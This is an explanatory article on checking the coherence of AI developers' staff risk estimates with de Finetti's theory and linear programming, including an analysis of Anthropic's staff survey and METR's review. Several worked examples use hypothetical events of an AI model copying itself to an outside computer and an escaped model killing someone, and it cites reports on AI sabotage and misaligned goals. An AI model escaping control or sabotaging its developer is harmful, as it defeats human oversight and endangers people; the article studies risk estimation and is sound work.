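# Checking the coherence of an AI developer's risk estimates with linear programming

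## What AI developers ask their staff, and what coherence means

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish ratings of how dangerous those models are, based partly on the judgements of their own staff. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research "very low", partly because of a survey of 16 employees. Nobody knows the true risk. Can an outsider still test the staff's judgements?

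Risk estimates can be checked to a degree without knowing the true risk, because probabilities have to fit together. A person who gives a 2% chance to some accident, and a 5% chance to the same accident with deaths, has made a mistake. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on this kind of observation in the 1930s, and called judgements that fit together "coherent". Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints, lets an auditor compute whether the answers to a questionnaire are coherent. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer has run such a check on its own staff's answers.

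### How developers collect risk judgements

Developers collect much of this information through surveys, in which staff often tick a box that stands for a range. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which covers AI use rather than risk, employees estimate how much of their work involved AI tools by choosing among bands of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on up to 100%. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people on whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop after a clarifying conversation with the respondents, but did not hold one. It based its decision mainly on a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on dealings with employees and on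 watching research work, rather than on the survey.

AI developers mostly publish their risk estimates as a word or two. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 report has four ratings: "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI models and known chemical and biological weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk, the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals, from "very low" to "low".

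Some ratings include a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". An ordering like this can serve as a constraint even without a number.

OpenAI instead rates what a model can do. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treats three models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and as below that level in AI self-improvement. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capabilities are sources of risk and do not measure harm in the world, so linking the two requires further judgements.

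A risk model supplies those further judgements. The modeller lays out the steps from a hazard to a harm and attaches a likelihood and a severity to each, asking experts in a structured way where data are short. Demand for such models is growing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define them. Risk models should suit a coherence check well, because the steps in a scenario depend on one another by design.

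Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects risk estimates that people have given in public. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's event is vaguer than Hinton's and presumably wider, so the two figures are hard to compare. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This makes any coherence check difficult, because someone who says "10%" in that sense may not believe that the probability is 10%.

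### Fair prices and atoms

De Finetti's theory starts from *random quantities*, which are numbers not yet known, such as the number of deaths that AI accidents will cause next year. An event is the simplest kind, counting as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A person's *prevision* for a random quantity is the fair price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays that quantity in dollars. This is their expected value, and for an event it is their probability. Someone who thinks an event is 2% likely regards $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

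Previsions for quantities and for events constrain each other. A person who assigns a 1% chance to an accident with at least 1,000 deaths cannot coherently expect fewer than 10 deaths on average, whatever they think about smaller accidents.

De Finetti did not mean the betting scheme literally, according to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), so nobody has to bet. The prices define what a probability is for an idealised person who has thought the matter through. This matters for estimates of extinction risk, because a real bet on human extinction could never be paid out.

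Suppose a questionnaire asks about two events in the coming year. Event A is that one of the developer's models copies itself to an outside computer. Event B is that a model that escaped this way during the year kills someone before the year ends. Two events can have up to four combinations, but B cannot happen without A, so only three are possible: both happen, only A happens, or neither happens. Each is an *atom*, a complete, logically possible combination of all the events in the questionnaire.

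A respondent's point estimates are *coherent* if at least one probability distribution over the atoms reproduces them all. For example, suppose B can happen only if A does, and she gives 5% for A and 2% for B. Her estimates are coherent because a distribution with 2% on the atom where both happen, 3% on A alone and 95% on neither reproduces them. If she instead gives 2% for A and 5% for B, her estimates are incoherent, because the atom where both happen must have probability 5%, which makes the probability of A at least 5%.

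The same failure can be shown with bets. At her own prices, she should be willing to buy a $100 ticket on B for $5 and sell a $100 ticket on A for $2, which leaves her $3 down. She stays $3 down if neither event happens, and also if both happen, because the two payouts cancel. If only A happens, she loses another $100. This is a *sure loss*, a combination of acceptable bets that loses money whatever happens. For any finite list of questions, a fitting distribution exists exactly when no sure loss does.

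Respondents skip questions and questionnaires leave out most events, but the theory needs only a *partial assessment*, one that covers some of the events. Suppose the respondent answers only the first question and puts A at 2%. Any figure from 0 to 2% for B is then coherent with her answer. Vicig and Seidenfeld state the general result, known as de Finetti's Fundamental Theorem of Prevision, that the coherent values for an event outside the assessment form a closed interval. The ends of that interval are the *sharpest bounds*, which can be computed by linear programming.

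A wide interval reflects missing information, not a fuzzy probability of the event itself. De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage compared the situation to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. The triangle has one definite area, but someone who knows only those two lengths can only place it between two limits.

### When two answers can clash

Two estimates, each between 0 and 100%, can be incoherent only if their events are logically linked, meaning that logic rules out at least one of the four combinations of the events happening or not. If all four combinations are possible and a respondent gives any probability *p* to A and any probability *q* to B, we can assign *pq* to both happening, *p*(1 − *q*) to A alone, (1 − *p*)*q* to B alone and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) to neither. None of these numbers is negative, they add up to 1, and they give A probability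 *p* and B probability *q*, so the estimates are coherent. This distribution treats the events as independent, but the respondent need not believe that they are, because coherence requires only that some distribution fit the estimates.

Each combination that logic rules out brings in one inequality:

- If B cannot happen without A, then B's probability is at most A's.
- If A and B cannot both happen, their probabilities add up to at most 100%.
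- If at least one of them must happen, their probabilities add up to at least 100%.

With three questions, the link can be harder to spot. A developer might ask for the probabilities of A, B, and "exactly one of A and B", where A and B are this time unrelated events. No two of the three questions are linked, yet answering 90% to all three is incoherent. If A and B each have a 90% chance, the chance that both happen is at least 80%, so the chance that exactly one happens is at most 20%.

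Answers to a questionnaire made up entirely of unrelated questions will therefore always pass, so an auditor learns something only where the questions overlap. Some published questions do overlap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. On a strict reading, the second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. But these are typical answers across a group, so no single researcher necessarily gave both.

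### Coherent and wrong

A coherent set of estimates can be badly wrong. In the two-question example, one respondent could answer 0.002% for A and 0.001% for B, and another could answer 90% for A and 80% for B. Both sets of answers are coherent, but at most one can be close to correct.

*Accuracy* is how close estimates come to what actually happens. *Calibration* describes a track record. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely will happen. Measuring either requires outcomes, and for catastrophes these are missing or would come too late to help. Checking coherence requires only the answers, so it is feasible but a weaker test. It can even mislead. Someone who gives 2.0% to A and 2.1% to B, when the best-informed judge would give 2% to each, is incoherent but nearly right.

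A coherence check leaves some serious doubts about staff surveys unresolved. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, was sceptical that employees are calibrated when they answer surveys about AI's effects on their work. Coherent answers can still be miscalibrated. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

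### More than 10%, and low

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, made two statements about AI risk that are consistent, though they sound contradictory. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company with a public warning about AI, and Hubinger backed him up. On the chance that AI kills all humans, Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio.

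The two remarks concern different events. The first is that some AI system, from any developer and perhaps not yet built, kills everyone by about 2036. The second, on the narrowest reading, is that the models existing in September 2026 kill everyone by then. The second event implies the first, so the estimates are coherent as long as the second is no higher than the first. A low figure for the second and one above 10% for the first easily satisfy this condition. If "risk" in the second remark also includes lesser disasters, all four combinations of the events occurring or not are possible, so any two probabilities for them are coherent.

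Hubinger put no number on "low", but if it means at most 1%, then on the narrow reading the two judgements together imply a probability of more than 9% for extinction by AI that did not yet exist. This fits the worry in the same post about AI systems that build smarter versions of themselves. The two judgements would contradict each other only if one added a premise that Hubinger plainly rejects, such as that nobody will ever build anything beyond the present models. Both estimates would then be for the same event.

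### What a check can return

An auditor who compares staff answers with a developer's published claim will get one of three results. One is that the answers are incoherent, such as 2% for escape and 5% for a killing by an escaped model. At least one answer must then change before anyone bases a claim on them, but the arithmetic doesn't show which.

If the answers are coherent, they may give useful bounds on other probabilities. If a respondent gives only one estimate, a 2% chance that a model escapes, her answer implies that the chance of an escaped model killing someone is at most 2%. If the developer claims that this chance is below 3%, her answer supports the claim to the extent that her judgement is reliable.

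Coherent answers can also leave bounds too wide to support a conclusion. If a respondent gives the killing a 1% chance and skips the question about escape, the chance of escape could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Her answer would not support a developer's claim that escape is unlikely.

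## A four-question staff questionnaire: testing point estimates

Suppose an AI developer gives one of its employees a short questionnaire before releasing a model. The questionnaire is invented for this example, and it concerns three events in the year after release:

- A: the model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.
- B: a safeguard fails, meaning that the filter built to block such requests lets some through.
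- C: a serious incident happens. By definition, this requires both the capability and the failure.

The developer asks for four probabilities. The employee gives 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.45 for "A or B" (at least one of the two) and 0.08 for C.

Her four answers are incoherent together, although any three of them are coherent. They look reasonable because she puts C below both A and B, as she must, and puts "A or B" above each of A and B but below their sum.

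### The atoms and the linear program

Three events can each happen or not, which gives eight combinations. C cannot happen without both A and B, so three of the combinations are impossible and five atoms remain. The event "A or B" adds no atoms, because A and B already determine whether it happens. In the table, 1 means the event happens, and the last column names each atom's unknown probability.

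| Atom | A | B | A or B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₁ |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₂ |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₃ |
| A and B, no incident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₄ |
| A and B, with an incident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₅ |

An auditor builds the atoms of a longer questionnaire in the same way, by listing the patterns of yes and no and striking out the impossible ones. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, give an example with six questions about combinations of five unrelated events. The six questions have 64 patterns, but only 20 are logically possible.

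The employee's answers are coherent if some probability distribution over the five atoms reproduces them. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which it happens, so each answer becomes one linear equation:

- All atoms together: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 1
- A: x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = 0.30
- B: x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 0.20
- A or B: x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 0.45
- C: x₅ = 0.08

No probability can be negative, so every x must also be at least 0. These are the constraints of a linear program. The only question at this stage is whether any solution exists, so there is nothing to maximize or minimize.

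No set of probabilities fits all her estimates. Adding the equations for A and B and subtracting the one for "A or B" gives x₄ + x₅ = 0.05. Her estimates for A and B add up to 0.50 and her estimate for "A or B" is 0.45, so the probability that both happen must be 0.05. But she gave a serious incident, which can happen only if both do, a probability of 0.08, which would make x₄ equal to −0.03.

With five equations and five unknowns, the auditor can solve for all the atoms. The only solution is 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, −0.03 and 0.08. These numbers add up to 1 and reproduce all four answers, but one of them is negative, so they are not a probability distribution.

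The same equations give a full list of the conditions for coherence in this questionnaire. Writing each x in terms of the answers and requiring it to be at least 0 gives five inequalities:

- P(A or B) is at most 1.
- P(A or B) is at least P(A).
- P(A or B) is at least P(B).
- P(C) is at least 0.
- P(A) + P(B) is at least P(A or B) + P(C).

The employee's answers satisfy the first four inequalities, which a careful reader might check by eye. They violate only the last, where the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 0.53. Because that inequality involves every answer, nobody could find the mistake by comparing her answers two or three at a time.

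### The certificate

The auditor can also prove the incoherence with bets. De Finetti's 1931 paper imagines a bookmaker who must accept any bet at the posted prices, in either direction. In a passage translated in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023), de Finetti says that a single bet might reveal only a love or fear of risk. A bookmaker who doesn't know which side the customer will take cannot skew the prices in one direction. De Finetti then describes probability calculus as "the mathematical theory that teaches us to be coherent".

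The employee acts as the bookmaker, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The auditor sells her a ticket on "A or B" for 45 cents and one on C for 8 cents, and buys from her a ticket on A for 30 cents and one on B for 20 cents. The auditor takes in 53 cents and pays 50 cents, a gain of 3 cents before any of the events happen. The tickets then pay out as follows.

| Atom | Auditor collects on A and B | Auditor pays on "A or B" and C | Auditor's total gain |
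|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | $0 | $0 | $0.03 |
| A only | $1 | $1 | $0.03 |
| B only | $1 | $1 | $0.03 |
| A and B, no incident | $2 | $1 | $1.03 |
| A and B, with an incident | $2 | $2 | $0.03 |

The auditor gains at least 3 cents in every atom, so the employee has a sure loss. The stakes (+1 on A, +1 on B, −1 on "A or B" and −1 on C) are the certificate. Anyone can check it with five rows of arithmetic, without trusting the software that found it.

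*De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives de Finetti's definition as a formula. Let pⱼ be the employee's answer to question j, and let vⱼ be 1 if the event happens in a given atom and 0 if it does not. Her answers are incoherent if there are stakes sⱼ, positive or negative, for which the sum of sⱼ(pⱼ − vⱼ) is below zero in every atom. That sum is her balance after all the bets. With the stakes above, the terms sⱼpⱼ add up to 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.45 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the terms sⱼvⱼ subtract either nothing or a further $1, so she loses either $0.03 or $1.03.

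A certificate also shows which answers conflict. If the questionnaire had a fifth question about an unrelated event, the auditor could set its stake to zero and still have a sure gain. None of the four stakes here can be zero, because any three of the answers are coherent together.

### Why there is always one or the other

The employee's answers either fit a distribution or expose her to a sure loss, but not both. If some distribution reproduced her answers, each ticket's price would equal its expected payout, so the auditor's expected gain from any combination of tickets would be zero. But a combination that gains at least 3 cents in every atom has an expected gain of at least 3 cents under any distribution.

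It is harder to see why one of the two must exist. The simplest picture comes from Section 1's example of a model that escapes (A) and an escaped model that kills someone (B). With the probability of A on the horizontal axis and that of B on the vertical, the three atoms are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A distribution over the atoms is a weighted average of these points, so the coherent pairs of answers fill the triangle with these corners. The incoherent answers, 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, give a point just outside the triangle, and the line along the triangle's sloping side separates the two.

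With four questions, the answers are a point in four dimensions, and the five rows of the atom table are the corners of a solid. The coherent answers fill this solid, and the employee's lie outside it. A general theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat boundary separates the solid from any point outside it. Here the boundary is P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) − P(C) = 0, and its coefficients, +1, +1, −1 and −1, are the auditor's stakes. All five corners are on the boundary or on the side opposite the employee's answers, so the employee loses whichever atom is true.

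This is an example of *duality*. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, built from the same numbers. The first program has the probability of each atom as an unknown, while its dual has one unknown for each stake and one constraint for each atom. Walley and colleagues prefer to work with the stakes because they can then compute directly from the answers, without introducing unknown probabilities.

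The two programs can also measure how serious an incoherence is. One finds the smallest total absolute change to the answers that makes them coherent. The other finds the largest gain the auditor can guarantee when no stake exceeds $1. By duality the two results are equal, and in the example both are 0.03. That change can be divided among the four answers in many ways, so choosing a repair requires another rule, which will come from the experiments on incoherence and error.

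### Bounds on an unanswered question

If the employee skips a question, the same equations determine which probabilities for that event are coherent with her other answers. If those answers are themselves coherent, de Finetti's fundamental theorem guarantees that these probabilities form a closed interval. Its endpoints are found by minimizing and maximizing the event's probability with a linear program.

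In Mundici's proof, each answer restricts the possible distributions to a flat slice of the set of all distributions. The overlap of these slices is a connected set that includes its boundary. The probability of the skipped event varies continuously over this set, so it takes every value from its minimum to its maximum, inclusive.

Suppose the employee had left out C. Her other answers still imply x₄ + x₅ = 0.05, so x₅ can range from 0 to 0.05, and these are the sharpest bounds on P(C). Her answers would support a developer's claim that the chance of a serious incident is at most 5%. They would be compatible with a claim of at most 1% but would not support it.

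We now restore C and leave out "A or B". Let y = x₄ + x₅ be the probability that both A and B happen. It must be at least 0.08, because a serious incident requires both, and at most 0.20, because that is the probability of B. P(A or B) equals 0.50 − y, so it lies between 0.30 and 0.42.

Repeating this for each question gives the following bounds.

| Question left out | Sharpest bounds from the other three answers | Her answer |
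|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.23 to 0.45 | 0.20 |
| A or B | 0.30 to 0.42 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 |

None of the intervals is empty, so any three of the four answers are coherent. Each answer misses its interval by 0.03, so an auditor would need to ask the employee which one she trusts least.

In betting terms, Maggis shows that the upper bound on an event is the lowest cost of a combination of tickets, bought or sold at the stated prices, that pays at least as much as a ticket on the event in every atom. Buying one ticket on A and one on B and selling one on "A or B" costs 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.05, and pays $1 whenever A and B both happen. This combination always pays at least as much as a ticket on C, so an employee with these prices should never pay more than 5 cents for C. The upper bound of 0.42 on "A or B" comes from buying one ticket on A and one on B and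 selling one on C. The lower bound of 0.30 comes from a ticket on A alone, which never pays more than a ticket on "A or B".

Sometimes the interval is a single point. If the employee answers 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.45 for "A or B", the probability of "A and B" can only be 0.05, even though nobody asked her for that figure.

An auditor can compute such bounds from a typed list of constraints with Pinference, a free package for the statistics language R. Its documentation, R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, shows how.

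### From Boole to general quantities

The problem predates de Finetti. In 1854 the English mathematician George Boole asked how to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. As Walley and colleagues describe it, Boole's most efficient method was close to a linear program. He wrote linear equations and inequalities for the unknown probabilities of the atoms, then eliminated the unknowns one by one. For two unrelated events, this method shows that the probability of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum.

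De Finetti solved the problem for unconditional probabilities and supplied a test of coherence, whereas Boole had assumed that the given probabilities were consistent. In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin recast Boole's problem as a linear program over the atoms. In *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) credit Hailperin with seeing that this works for any logical combination of events. They prove that finding the best bounds is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast on every large questionnaire is unlikely to exist. Bruno and Gilio also described a linear programming approach, in connection with de Finetti's theorem.

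Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extended the theorem from events to more general quantities and allowed the inputs to include bounds and orderings as well as exact figures. These changes made it much more useful for questionnaires.

Orderings are useful because people often find it easier to compare two risks than to estimate either. Suppose another employee gives 0.45 for "A or B" and otherwise says only that A is at least as likely as B. The ordering adds the inequality P(A) ≥ P(B) to the program. P(A) and P(B) must add up to at least 0.45, so P(A) is at least 0.225. It is at most 0.45 because A can't be more likely than "A or B".

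The number of deaths from serious incidents is an example of a general quantity. We assume that it cannot exceed 1,000. The first employee's answers on A, B and "A or B" cap the chance of an incident at 0.05, so they also cap her expected number of deaths at 50, although she answered no question about deaths. Without an assumed maximum number of deaths, her answers would put no upper limit on the expected number.

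### Bets that nobody can settle

The betting argument is hard to apply to the question about human extinction, because a bet on extinction could never be paid out. A buyer who cared about money would pay nothing for a ticket on extinction, even if she thought it very likely, and a seller would accept any price, so the ticket's price would not measure what either of them believes.

According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Berkovitz also argues that de Finetti used bets to measure existing opinions, not to define probability. De Finetti knew that bets measure opinions imperfectly, because the value of money does not rise in proportion to the amount, people may not care enough about small bets, and a bettor facing a clever bookmaker has reasons to hide an opinion.

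Another objection applies even to events that can be settled, such as C. The employee may never bet on her answers, so she may have no reason to care about a hypothetical loss of 3 cents. Several philosophers have complained that the betting argument gives a practical reason to be coherent, when the question is whether incoherent beliefs are faulty as beliefs. Berkovitz rejects this complaint, arguing that de Finetti valued probabilities as instruments and so would not have separated practical from epistemic reasons.

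Another argument for coherence doesn't rely on bets. It scores each set of answers by its distance from what happens, so lower scores are better. The score, called the *quadratic penalty* or Brier score, is the sum over all questions of the squared difference between the answer and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A rival set of answers differs from the employee's by one percentage point on each question: 0.31 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.44 for "A or B" and 0.07 for C. This set is coherent, since 0.31 + 0.21 exceeds 0.44 + 0.07.

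| Atom | Penalty for her answers | Penalty for the rival set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.3389 | 0.3387 |
| A only | 0.8389 | 0.8387 |
| B only | 1.0389 | 1.0387 |
| A and B, no incident | 1.4389 | 1.4187 |
| A and B, with an incident | 2.2789 | 2.2787 |

The rival set has a lower penalty than the employee's answers in every atom, and she can know this today, before any of the events has happened. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to calculate the penalty, but her answers would still have been further from the truth than the rival set. Someone who agrees with de Finetti that unverifiable events have no probability would reject that last claim, but on that view the developer should not have asked about extinction.

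### The accuracy theorem

The example is a case of a general theorem. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove it in two parts:

- For every incoherent set of answers, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every atom.
- For a coherent set, no different set of answers has a penalty that is as low or lower in every atom.

De Finetti began this line of argument with the quadratic penalty, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every *proper* penalty. A penalty is proper if a person minimizes her expected penalty by stating her real probability. For example, if she believes that an event has a 60% chance, her expected quadratic penalty is 0.24 if she says 0.60 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65, so she does better by being honest. If the penalty were the plain difference between answer and outcome, she would expect 0.48 for saying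 0.60 and 0.47 for saying 0.65. That penalty is not proper, because it rewards her for exaggerating.

For the quadratic penalty, the proof uses the same geometry as the betting argument. The penalty is the squared distance between the answers and the corner that represents the true atom. Moving from a point outside the solid of coherent answers to the nearest point of the solid reduces the distance to every corner. In the example, the shortest route raises A and B and lowers "A or B" and C, all by equal amounts. These directions match the auditor's stakes, because the auditor buys the tickets that the employee has priced too low and sells her those she has priced too high.

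The theorem does not guarantee that every coherent correction is an improvement. If the employee changed only C, cutting it from 0.08 to 0.05, her answers would become coherent, but her penalty if a serious incident happened would rise from 2.279 to 2.335. Every set of answers that beats hers under the quadratic penalty changes all four.

The improvement that the theorem guarantees can be small. In four of the five atoms, the rival set gains only 0.0002, too little for any developer to notice. The gain is larger when the estimates are more incoherent. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. Answers of 0.60 and 0.90 would score better by at least 0.035 whatever happened.

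The theorem assumes that there are finitely many questions, that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on each answer, and that the penalty is proper and continuous. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the penalty need not be a sum over separate questions. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) prove that, for a large class of proper penalties, coherence defined by penalties is equivalent to coherence defined by bets, so an auditor who uses either argument will reject the same sets of answers.

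### Which penalty?

The main criticism of the accuracy argument is that it depends on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the plain difference, no set of answers can beat the employee's in every atom. Her answers add up to 1.03, so her penalty is 1.03 if none of the events happens and 4 − 1.03 = 2.97 if they all do. Any other set that lowers one of these penalties raises the other by at least as much.

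Defenders reply that a penalty which rewards exaggeration is a bad measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a more general defence by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argues that any coherent set of probabilities could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. Under an improper penalty, for some of these sets, a person who held one would expect another set to do at least as well, and could rationally switch to it. Critics answer that the test for a proper penalty begs the question, because it weights the two outcomes by *p* and 1 − *p* and so treats beliefs as coherent probabilities before the argument has shown that they should be.

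Requiring a proper penalty still leaves a choice of penalties, and different ones can favour different corrections. The *logarithmic penalty* is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what happened, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. Under this penalty, the rival set of 0.31, 0.21, 0.44 and 0.07 no longer scores better than the employee's answers in every atom. If a serious incident happens, the rival set's penalty is 6.21 and hers is 6.14, mostly because the rival set has a lower probability for the incident. A different coherent set, 0.3092, 0.2070, 0.4393 and 0.0769, has a lower logarithmic penalty than hers in every atom, but a higher quadratic penalty if only A happens.

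The employee could therefore keep her own answers on the grounds that each of the two improvements she has been offered risks a worse score under the other penalty. The encyclopedia attributes this objection to unpublished work by Aaron Bronfman. The objection fails if one penalty is the right one, and the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers two attempts to show from more basic principles that the quadratic penalty is. For an auditor, the objection matters mainly when proposing new answers, because the old ones can be improved on under either penalty.

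Another objection is that the accuracy argument can conflict with the evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and who gives 0.70 to heads and 0.60 to tails. Every set of answers that beats these under the quadratic penalty changes the 0.70, the one figure with good evidence behind it. The employee may be in the same position. If her 0.30 for A came from a long record of tests and her 0.08 for C was a guess, she has good reason to keep the first and reconsider the second, even though on the accuracy argument alone she should change both.

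The argument also assumes that the answers do not influence the events, and a staff survey can easily violate this assumption. If employees give a high probability to a safeguard failing, the developer may fix the safeguard. Comparing two sets of answers atom by atom is then misleading, because the other set might have led to a different atom. This problem affects the betting argument less, because the employee loses at least 3 cents whichever atom her answers help bring about.

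## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff on Claude Opus 4.6: interval and missing answers

The employee who answered the four-question questionnaire gave exact figures, but staff often tick a box that covers a range, and some never answer. Both happened in the survey Anthropic used in February 2026 to rate the risk from AI that automates research. An auditor can handle ranges and missing answers with the same linear program, after turning each equation into a pair of inequalities.

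### The survey and the follow-up

Anthropic surveyed its staff because its automated tests no longer settled whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On one suite of research tasks, Anthropic had treated any score below 0.6 as good evidence that a model could not, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that its conclusion rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff, and that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

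The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was possible already. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16 and wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

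Anthropic contacted the five because several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a high estimate for replacement, which amounts to an informal coherence check. For example, some thought the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help. An entry-level researcher has to handle such tasks, so replacement cannot be more likely than success at them. Anyone who puts replacement above 50% and success at week-long tasks below 50% is incoherent, provided that both answers concern the same version of the model. The two answers are consistent if the respondent expected three months of improvements to fix the problem with long tasks.

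However, Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. An employee who ticked "unlikely" but contradicted that elsewhere in the survey would have kept that answer. A respondent could also have resolved a contradiction by raising the figure for week-long tasks instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first. He saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

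### METR's two reviews

METR read the survey questions and other unpublished material for its review of the Risk Report. It wrote two versions of the review and sent both to Anthropic on April 27. One covers the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the other allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but allowed both versions to be published without redactions.

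The two versions of METR's review differ mainly over a missing answer. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question, because this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. On METR's count, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to give this count in a revised report.

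The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but the Risk Report left out "modest". METR called this a minor issue and expected Anthropic to restore the word, but the omission affects what can be inferred from the answers. Unrestricted improvements include modest ones, so replacement is at least as likely with unrestricted improvements as with modest ones. An answer below 50% for the modest version therefore sets no upper limit on the probability for the unrestricted version. Someone who doubts that three months of modest improvements would be enough could still think that larger improvements over the same period would be.

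METR gave more weight to the width of the answer ranges. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the probability at 0.1% and one who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

METR also made several smaller criticisms about bias. Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards low answers, as could a conversation with a colleague. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though, and had no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case. It also doubted that people who have spent little time with a model can judge what it might do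 with better software. This is awkward for Anthropic, which had deliberately included staff who were not heavy users to make the group more representative.

METR accepted the "very low" rating anyway, because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR and Anthropic therefore differed over how much the survey could support, and an auditor can calculate how much it does.

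### Ranges as prices

De Finetti's fair price is a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket. An interval assessment has two prices. The *lower prevision* is the highest price at which she would surely buy, and the *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which she would surely sell. She may refuse to trade at prices in between. A point estimate is an interval whose two prices are equal. A person who gives no answer has committed only to buying a ticket for nothing and selling it for the full dollar, so a missing answer on an event is the interval [0, 1].

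Intervals are *consistent* if they contain at least one coherent set of point estimates. If they do not, the auditor can make a guaranteed profit from the person who gave the intervals by selling her some tickets at her lower prices and buying others from her at her upper prices.

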